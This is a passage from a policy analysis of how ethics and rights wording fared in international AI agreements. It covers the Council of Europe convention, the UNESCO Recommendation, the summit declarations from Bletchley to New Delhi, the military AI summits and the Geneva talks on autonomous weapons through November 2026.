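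Those who want to separate safety from ethics can cite the same case. The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and does not mention AI, yet it was enough to decide the case. A safety agreement that omits rights does not repeal them. Negotiators who fear that a court might misread the omission could add a sentence saying that nothing in the agreement limits existing human rights obligations.

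Existing protection is uneven. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, with a declaration that generally prevents people from relying on it directly in American courts. New rights wording could therefore help people most in these two countries, which lead in AI, if their governments accepted it in an enforceable form. Neither is likely to do so. Campaigners could quote the same wording from a voluntary declaration, but it would be of little use to a judge, so the argument that rights wording helps courts and citizens mainly supports a binding rights treaty.

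### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Such a treaty exists, though it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its main duties are these:

- Each party takes measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, and to protect equality, privacy and democratic processes.
- It ensures that people affected by a system with significant effects on human rights can get enough information to contest a decision, and can complain to an authority.
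- It has risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed throughout a system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate".
- It considers whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

Most of the convention's articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can comply by keeping laws it already has. The convention applies existing obligations to a new technology, and the Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that no provision is meant to create new human rights.

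Even negotiators who broadly shared these values struggled over the wording. A draft from December 2023, in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, has three bracketed versions of one preamble clause. The bluntest condemned the "documented and ongoing use" of AI by "some States" for repression. Another referred to "unethical uses". The final clause omits both the accusation against particular states and the word "unethical". In it, the parties are "concerned by the misuse" of AI and oppose its use for repressive purposes in violation of human rights law.

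#### Companies, security and research

Public authorities, and companies acting for them, must follow the Council of Europe's AI convention. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the convention's explanatory report, voluntary measures are one way to meet the duty to address these risks. Press reports during the talks attributed the choice given to parties largely to American pressure. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that the lack of clarity is especially serious because private companies do so much of AI development. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly urged members to apply the convention fully to companies, according to CAIDP's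 *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

The declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. If a system used for national security also has civilian uses, the convention still covers those uses. It does not cover national defence at all.

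A less noticed exemption, which matters more for frontier AI, covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very powerful model in secret might therefore have no duties under the convention until release, although the parties should exchange information about risks that arise in research. The rest of the convention also has little safety content. The word "safe" appears only in the title of an article on "safe innovation", which calls on governments to allow supervised test environments. The leading legal model is therefore not a working example of safety and ethics together, though this does not prove that a joint text must neglect safety, because the Council of Europe set out to write a human rights treaty.

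#### Signatures and ratifications

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the United States, which signed under President Biden. Only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

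This slow progress does not necessarily mean the ethics language is to blame. The cybercrime convention had the same entry requirement and took about 28 months to meet it. The AI convention had been open for 25 months in October. It is behind, but not by enough to show that governments have rejected it.

The signatures are also poor evidence about states that bear harms without building models. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, most of them in the Americas and none in Africa. Other countries can join only after the convention is in force, and only if they are invited with the consent of every party. The convention has wording on equality but no fund and no duty to share technology, so it would not give the Group of 77 most of what it asks for.

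### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's ethics language went further, and far more governments accepted it. All 193 of its member states at the time, including China and Russia, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021.

| | Council of Europe convention | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds states that ratify, once in force | None |
| Acceptance | 21 signatories, one ratification | 193 member states |
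| Main subjects | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law | Human rights, fairness, gender, the environment, culture, education, work |
| Private companies | Each state chooses how to cover them | Guidance |

The Recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China accepted this while operating one of the world's largest surveillance networks. It risked little by doing so, because nobody can enforce the text. Roytburg and Miller find the Recommendation strong on fairness, but say it offers fewer technical solutions and does not engage with long-term catastrophic risks.

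Decouplers can take the two texts as a warning that negotiators get broad ethics language only by giving up legal force or accepting large exemptions. UNESCO's defenders would answer that the Recommendation was meant to start work inside governments, and the agency has since helped dozens of countries assess how ready they are to apply it. Those assessments give ministries in countries without AI companies a practical reason to take part, which a promise about training runs would not. The Recommendation's adoption does not show whether the United States would accept such language, because the country was outside UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

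## Whether disputed words caused states to refuse the AI summit declarations

Since 2023 the United States has endorsed AI summit declarations with extensive ethics language, refused one, and then endorsed another with hardly any such language. If the wording caused the refusal, drafters can regain such a government's support by substituting terms that keep most of the meaning. New wording won't help if the government refused because it dislikes regulation or expects no benefit from the agreement.

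### The texts side by side

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 states and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. It addressed human rights, fairness and bias as well as the dangers of the most advanced models. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two texts with different supporters. Leaders of ten states and the EU adopted the shorter one, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), also published by the UK Government. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU issued the longer one, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

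The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement and a list of its 60 signatories. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers. Other counts for New Delhi range from 88 to 91, apparently because governments kept joining after the summit.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
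|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 states, EU | 10 states, EU | 27 states, EU | 58 states, EU, African Union Commission | 87 states, EU, a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main value-laden terms | "human rights", "fairness", "inclusive", "trustworthy" | "democratic values", "human rights", "gender diversity" | "shared equitably", "inclusive", "human rights" | "inclusive", "sustainable", "ethical", "human rights", "gender equality" | "trustworthy", "democratizing", "social empowerment" |
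| Severe risks | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None described | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | None; only "information integrity" | None; only "potential security aspects" |
| Most concrete commitment | Support for a research network on frontier AI safety | Cooperation between safety institutes | A plan for proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | An AI platform and observatories on energy and jobs | None; voluntary platforms and guidelines |

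In 2023 and 2024 the United States accepted nearly all the wording it reportedly objected to in Paris. In Seoul, for example, ministers wrote that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably", encouraged developers to consider their environmental footprint and supported the Sustainable Development Goals. The wording had barely changed by the Paris summit, but the United States had a new administration. The words therefore can't have caused the refusal by themselves, though they could still have mattered to an administration that disliked them.

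Disputed wording explains China's record even less well. China signed both a Paris statement calling for AI that is "human rights based" and a New Delhi text that does not mention human rights. Its absence from the Seoul leaders' text, which refers to "democratic values", may reflect the makeup of that session, a small gathering of mostly American allies. China attended the Seoul ministers' session but did not endorse the ministers' text either, although that text does not contain the phrase. Brazil and Ireland, like China, were on the Bletchley list but not on the Seoul ministers' list, so a missing name does not necessarily mean that a government objected to the text.

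### The refusals in Paris

The French hosts put two disputed words, "inclusive" and "sustainable", in the title of their "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". In *Leaked*, Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025, ten days after Donald Trump took office, and doubted that the new administration would sign a text so focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. On 7 February, EU officials sent member states another version under the same title (Council of the European Union, 2025). The disputed words are the same in both drafts and the final text.

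The most noticeable edit concerned governance. In the 7 February version, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the January draft and the final text they only take note of discussions in international forums.

According to a Times report carried by Storyfa, the United States pressed the French hosts to remove terms such as "inclusive", "ethical" and "sustainable for people and the planet". If so, the French kept them, and nobody learned whether the United States would have signed a revised statement.

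#### American reasons

The United States did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, so accounts of its reasons come from others. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks mentioned only the language on multilateralism, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation.

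Vice President JD Vance's speech fits the last explanation best. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and data protection law. But he also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI, so he was not yet rejecting international rules altogether. Kratsios rejected them at the Security Council seven months later.

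Regulation only partly explains the US refusal, because the Paris statement was non-binding and did not mention the European laws that Vance attacked. Signing would have cost American companies nothing directly, but it would have associated the administration with a host who was defending regulation at the same summit. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that President Macron told delegates AI needed rules to move forward.

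The objection to regulation is also hard to separate from the objection to words. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech, including avoiding excessive regulation and removing ideological bias from AI. An official who believes that regulators use the word "inclusive" to justify controlling what a model may output would see the word and the regulation as parts of the same problem. Worldcrunch took a similar view after the summit, arguing that the wording was out of step with the administration's vocabulary but that the real problem was its worldview.

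#### British reasons

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but its spokesperson complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. On this account, Britain refused because the declaration had too little content, whereas the Americans apparently objected to the content it had.

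The complaint about security had some basis. At Bletchley and Seoul, Britain had helped write texts about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Seoul ministers had planned to work out, in time for Paris, the thresholds at which risks from advanced models become severe, but the Paris statement does not mention them. Part of the reason was the organisers' view of the risks. According to Transformer, the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A footnote in the February version also limited the statement to civil uses of AI, which would have excluded military uses but not terrorists' use of language models.

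Other accounts are harder to reconcile with the official explanation that the text lacked substance. Someone close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", and a British government source quoted by PYMNTS mentioned specific language that Britain had been unable to amend. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

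Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had argued before the summit that Britain should "strongly consider" staying out if the Americans did. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration's lead and said it had acted in the national interest.

Britain joined other agreements in Paris, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC. This makes it unlikely that the word "sustainable" was the obstacle. It also shows that a government can accept a subject in a narrower text after refusing the general declaration, as supporters of separate tracks would predict.

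### What changed in New Delhi

A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. This at first appears to refute the idea that wording mattered in Paris, because many accounts describe the Indian text in the same language. Fortune (2026) writes that it was built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development". The National (2026) reports the Indian government's statement that the declaration stresses sharing the benefits of AI "equitably".

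None of these three words is in the declaration. Its opening sentence says that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity", without specifying how. "Equitably" comes from the Indian government's summary, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. So the endorsement doesn't show that the Trump administration has accepted "equitable" in an AI text. Countries that wanted the word could still find it in the host's summary of what they had signed.

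The Indian drafters kept many of the subjects of the Paris statement but described them differently.

| Subject | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and environment | "sustainable for people and the planet" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Poorer countries | "reduce digital divides" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Social groups | "inclusive"; "gender equality" | "uplift all sections of society" |
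| Development | "Sustainable Development Goals" | "shared developmental aspirations" |
| Rules | "coordination in international governance" | "appropriate policy frameworks" |
| The goal | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |

The New Delhi text does not mention human rights or use an equivalent term. It also leaves out "governance", the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, all of which were in the Paris statement.

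The value-laden term that remained in the declaration, "democratizing", is deliberately ambiguous. It refers to access to AI, and in the title of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI it does not call for elections, so China could accept it. A developing country can read it as a claim to affordable computing power and the United States as an invitation to buy American chips and models, and the declaration does not say who should pay.

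Nearly every promise in the New Delhi declaration comes with a limit. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, compared with once in the Paris text. Governments mostly "take note of" the new platforms and guidelines, which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

Most of the declaration's cautious wording was in place before the summit began. A revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version and just as voluntary. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether India softened the text to win over the United States, softened it to satisfy someone else, or wanted a text like this from the start.

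Most of the countries that had supported ethics language still signed the declaration with softer wording. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 51 are on the New Delhi list, including France, Germany, Canada and Brazil. The missing seven include South Africa, Nigeria and Uruguay, and their absence may be unrelated to the text. Governments that defend the terms "inclusive" and "human rights" at the UN were evidently prepared to sign a summit declaration that omitted those terms.

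### Four explanations for the American endorsement

The same American administration decided whether to sign the Paris and New Delhi declarations, which gives a comparison of the two one advantage over comparing Seoul with Paris. But several other things changed between Paris and New Delhi along with the wording.

#### Softer wording

The explanation that best fits the reporting from Paris is that the Americans objected to certain words and signed after India left them out. The administration had also stated its dislike of such language in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, CSIS notes, criticised international efforts for promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values".

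UN work on cybersecurity shows that disputed words cannot fully explain the refusals. A working group there completed its final report by consensus in 2025, so the United States could have blocked it but let it through. In a later statement, the United States acknowledged the report's benefits, but dissociated itself from five paragraphs and said that it was "deeply disappointed" by references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. It also accepted the significance of the permanent UN forum that followed, although it insisted on limiting the cost.

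The difference may be partly procedural, because summit hosts do not usually invite explanations of position as the UN does. Hosts could publish such statements next to the list of endorsers, which might let a reluctant government sign without the others having to give up the disputed words. This would work only if that government cared enough about the rest of the text to sign on those terms.

#### No commitments

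Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US endorsement at New Delhi might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new governance bodies. This is consistent with New Delhi, but lack of legal force alone does not explain why the United States declined to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding and made only modest promises.

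The Paris declaration did support institutions. Its signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's panel and dialogue and promised to align their work on governance. A government that expects voluntary arrangements to become rules later would care about this difference. The summits therefore fit the narrower explanation, that the United States will sign a text that builds nothing new at the UN, better than the idea that it objects to commitments in general. But the cybersecurity forum is hard to explain even this way.

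#### The host

India had more to offer the Trump administration than France did. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and critical minerals. Prime Minister Modi also was not promoting a large body of AI regulation that American companies disliked. Refusing India's declaration would have embarrassed a partner with which Washington was trying to build closer ties.

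But India also co-chaired the Paris summit, and the United States still did not sign. India presumably had less influence over the wording there, since France led the drafting. The host's identity may therefore have mattered partly because hosts choose the wording.

A related possibility is that the US administration did not want to sign alongside China. In Paris, Vance warned governments against AI deals with authoritarian regimes, and Worldcrunch reports that he left a dinner just before China's vice premier spoke. The New Delhi list a year later includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, but their presence evidently did not stop the United States from joining.

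#### Changed interests

Between the two summits, an executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export American AI systems, and Kratsios promoted it in his New Delhi speech. He said that Trump had repealed an earlier export rule that had placed India in "a supposed second tier", and that most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States. A declaration about wide adoption and access to AI resources suited this message.

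But Kratsios did not explain the endorsement, and other parts of his speech are hard to reconcile with it. He said the UN's Global Dialogue sustained an atmosphere of fear, and told governments that they could serve their people without joining "purely symbolic" efforts, a phrase critics would also apply to the declaration his government endorsed that week.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is also easier to explain by its interests than by the reasons it gave for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text contains less on global governance than the Paris statement and nothing specific on threats to national security. If those gaps justified a refusal in 2025, they should have justified one in 2026. Britain could reasonably reply that an unclear passage on governance is worse than none, because others may later cite it, but this does not address its complaint about security.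 Relations with Washington could explain both decisions, but so could several other motives that no official has stated.

#### The view that interests matter more than words

Some analysts would conclude that governments first decide whether an agreement serves them and then look for words to praise or blame. CSIS's account of the United States and China fits this view. In that account, the United States wants its technology to become the standard in practice, which international bodies could hinder, while China backs UN-based governance to weaken American leadership and gain influence among developing countries. This would explain why China signs texts whose wording differs so much.

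The view that interests rather than wording explain the refusals is hard to disprove, because an analyst can nearly always find an interest that fits a decision after it has been made. It also ignores the consequences of words. The Trump administration has told its own agencies which words to use, and some of its supporters would object if it signed a text that praised diversity, so avoiding their criticism is also an interest. The Americans would have had no reason to ask the French to remove the words if they had not mattered to anyone.

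### How much the summits can prove

Four summits cannot show which of these explanations is right. The American government refused only once, and by the time it signed again, the ethics language, the references to governance, the host and American commercial plans had all changed. Isolating the effect of the words would require two texts that differed only in vocabulary, or a record of what American negotiators asked for in New Delhi and what they got.

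The United States joined two earlier texts that contained plenty of ethics language, so such language does not always keep it away. Most of the states that favour this language can still accept an agreement without it. Ethics language and severe risks can also appear together, as in the Bletchley and Seoul ministers' texts, or both be absent, as in the New Delhi text. The Paris text has only the ethics language.

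A drafter can easily test an objection by offering to change the disputed word. If a government objects to "inclusive" and signs once the host removes it, the word mattered. If the government makes a new demand instead, the disagreement lies elsewhere and the host can restore the word. This test never took place in Paris, because the text stayed the same. A government may keep asking for deletions without intending to sign, so a host should first obtain a promise to sign if the change is made.

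### The declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which allows a second comparison. The value-laden word "responsible" has stayed in the title while support has fallen.

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
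| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | Yes | No |

In The Hague, governments endorsed a short call for the responsible use of military AI in line with international law, which left almost everything else open. The Seoul text, which China did not endorse, was more detailed. It covered risk assessments and human control, including human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's acceptance of that idea in a text it had negotiated directly with the United States suggests that the idea was not the main obstacle in Seoul.

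The A Coruña text had 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and testing. These are closer to instructions for armed forces than to the language about equity and the climate that the Trump administration attacks. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Some delegates told reporters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign.

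The military declarations therefore support, but do not prove, the view that states become more cautious as a text includes more about what they should do. Between Seoul and A Coruña, diplomatic relations worsened and the American government changed, as it had between the civilian summits in Seoul and Paris. Military AI also involves secrets and wartime advantages, which hardly arise in a declaration about access to computing power.

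The United States refused the military text at A Coruña about two weeks before it endorsed the civilian one at New Delhi, so a general shift in its attitude toward international AI declarations cannot explain the endorsement. The New Delhi text asked very little of governments, while the A Coruña principles concerned how they should command and test their weapons. If the United States refused because of those principles, removing value-laden terms would not have been enough, and the drafters would have had to weaken the principles themselves.

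## Whether deliberate ambiguity lasts once an agreement is applied

Ambiguous wording can persuade governments to sign an agreement they would reject if it were more precise, but the agreement achieves little if they later ignore the ambiguous passages or dispute what they mean. The most systematic evidence on this comes from national human rights institutions, the commissions and ombudsmen that governments set up to monitor respect for rights at home.

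### Firm and flexible terms in the Paris Principles

The effect of vague wording is hard to measure because negotiators usually make a provision vague when some states dislike it. If those states later neglect the provision, the cause may be their dislike rather than the wording. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies a text that largely avoids this problem, the Paris Principles, which are a non-binding standard for the design of human rights institutions. Existing institutions led the drafting at a three-day workshop in October 1991, and governments had almost no opportunity to dilute the parts they disliked before the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1993. Some of its terms are firm and others flexible. For example, an institution's mandate "shall" be set out in a constitution or a law, but an institution "may" be authorised to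 hear complaints.

Linos and Pegram recorded 22 formal safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. They compared the safeguards that the Principles specify firmly with the rest, and added case studies. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, even though the whole text was voluntary. Authoritarian states either ignored the flexible terms or reduced their efforts on them. Linos and Pegram describe the effects of wording as large, and their data suggest that specifying a task flexibly has the same effect as omitting it.

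On this evidence, a soft clause may have no effect on the governments it was most meant to influence, although negotiators who settle for one tend to assume it has perhaps half the effect of a firm one. The same result suggests that firm wording can change what states do even when it is not legally binding, which is good news for anyone drafting an AI declaration.

The study measured safeguards on paper, which an authoritarian government can adopt without letting the institution do its work. The Principles also came to be enforced, to a degree, by a committee of the institutions' own worldwide association. The committee grades each member against them, and only members with the top grade get full speaking rights at the UN Human Rights Council. No similar body grades governments on AI declarations. Finally, a clause with "may" permits a state to do nothing, unlike a qualifier such as "appropriate".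 The result therefore gives more reason to avoid optional clauses than to avoid qualifiers.

### The Israel-Jordan water agreement

The water annex to the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan mixes exact quantities with open-ended promises. It specifies how much Israel may take from the Yarmouk river, leaves the rest to Jordan, and requires Israel to deliver water to Jordan from the north. The two governments also "shall cooperate in finding sources" for another 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan, but the annex does not specify the source or who pays. It also has no rule for dividing the water in a shortage.

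The shortage came in the winter of 1998-99, one of the driest on record. Israeli officials announced that they would cut deliveries sharply, arguing that both countries should share the hardship. Jordan replied that the treaty promised fixed amounts. After a diplomatic crisis, Israel largely backed down.

Itay Fischhendler (2008) concluded in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* and a companion article that the open wording had helped both governments get the treaty past critics at home, because each could present it as a better bargain than the other side would have admitted. During the drought, the same wording caused conflict because the parties had to choose a reading and had no agreed way to do so.

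The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan survived, and demanding a drought rule then might have prevented the two countries from making peace. Their joint water committee met regularly, but it had equal numbers from each side and no way to break a tie. Israel controlled the supply, so Jordan would have gone short of water while the two argued. When a text doesn't settle a question, the party that controls what is in dispute acts on its own reading first.

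### "Human control" in the autonomous weapons talks

The longest test of deliberate ambiguity involving AI is in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2014 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they held three informal meetings before creating a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Because they have not yet adopted any rules, the talks show what happens to open wording over years of bargaining, but not how armies would apply it.

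#### The rival phrases

Campaigners have wanted "meaningful human control" since about 2013. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged the experts to keep such control over the use of force, and the International Committee of the Red Cross used the phrase in the headline of its statement to the Review Conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters chose the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where a soldier has a few seconds to approve whatever the machine proposes.

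The United States has resisted the phrase throughout. Pentagon policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials argue that a commander exercises judgement when deciding when and where to launch a weapon, and that hands-on control afterwards does not always make an attack more accurate or more lawful. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to react faster than a person can. "Control" suggests that someone can still intervene after launch, so choosing between "control" and "judgment" affects which weapons a state could keep.

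Russia accepts the term "human control" but not a common standard for it. In September 2026 its delegate said that the "specific forms and methods of such control" should be left to states, according to a transcript from the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

#### Three versions of the wording

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, tried to combine the two camps' language in a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round from 2024 to 2026.

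| Version | Wording | Its function |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 draft | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | States would ban systems that lack it |
| December 2025 draft | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | It "is needed" for compliance with the law; states "should" ensure it through listed measures |
| Elements adopted in September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | A requirement for complying with existing law, with a revised list of measures |

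Both camps could read the qualifier "context-appropriate" their own way. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), delegations were still debating the meaning of the whole phrase in September 2025, but by then 42 states were ready to deliver a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations.

The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), reduced the ambiguity by listing what states should do. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out by itself. They should make sure it can be deactivated in time and cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement. Humans should assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". An officer could act on most of this without a definition of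 "context-appropriate". Elsewhere, the draft prohibited using a system whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires.

Much of this detail was later deleted. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that Belgium warned in March 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats pressed for large cuts, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article by 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The deleted passages would have required systems to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and humans to review targets identified by AI. The cuts took place in a closed meeting, without cameras or civil society observers. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not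 keep up with the changes.

Only one of these deletions concerned ethics. "Predictable" and "reliable" are engineering terms, and human review of a target is a specific act. Apparently, a reluctant power may object to a clear duty as much as to a value-laden term. The Pentagon's 2023 directive had provisions similar to some of those deleted, although the Trump administration had ordered it revised in June. The United States may have wanted to keep the practice without an international rule, or it may have been about to change the practice too.

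The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria told the preparatory committee that the result was "quite below our expectations" and that fundamental changes had been made at the last minute, but it wanted the result to serve as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch takes a similar view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The change to "control and human judgment" also created an ambiguity. On a strict reading, "human" now describes only the judgment, so a state might later argue that software can supply the control. Greece was willing to accept the later wording but preferred an earlier version, according to another United Nations transcript.

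#### Competing readings before adoption

Hours before they adopted the text, delegations began to settle how they would read it. In a session recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair read out agreed understandings of the paragraph that describes an autonomous weapon. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The paragraph excludes attacks in which people have chosen a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group they have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. Without this explanation, a state could have programmed a weapon to search for tanks in general and claimed that people had chosen the group.

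Türkiye then used the same session to keep other terms open to interpretation. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant human control over a weapon. Türkiye also took "must" to refer only to each state's existing obligations. Future negotiators can cite this statement as well as the chair's, which resolved one ambiguity.

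### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, received the expert group's report and had to decide what the group should do next. The proposals differed mainly on whether the result should be binding.

| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
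| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in one year |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states listed no prohibitions in their proposal (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They wanted negotiators to build on the September elements. The United States argued that armies could apply a voluntary text at once and update it as technology changed, that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also saw no need for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China's position has been less clear. In September it said only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

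Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported the treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Nine states abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The two totals come from different meetings and are not directly comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from the word "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines.

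#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. The rest of the week's bargaining took place largely behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty, reconstructs how the mandate changed:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put brackets around the operative parts of Schialer's proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
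- On Friday afternoon the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
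- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions removed in the last step. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

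#### The adopted mandate

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese online news report, describes the expert group's mandate as set out in the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as adopted. The group is to work out an instrument by consensus, but the mandate leaves open what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of the law of armed conflict apply to autonomous weapons, and how to implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must also recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

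The first session is on 1-5 March 2027, and the final report is due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028. The group has 20 days of formal meetings to write the instrument, after spending 30 days on its elements over the previous three years.

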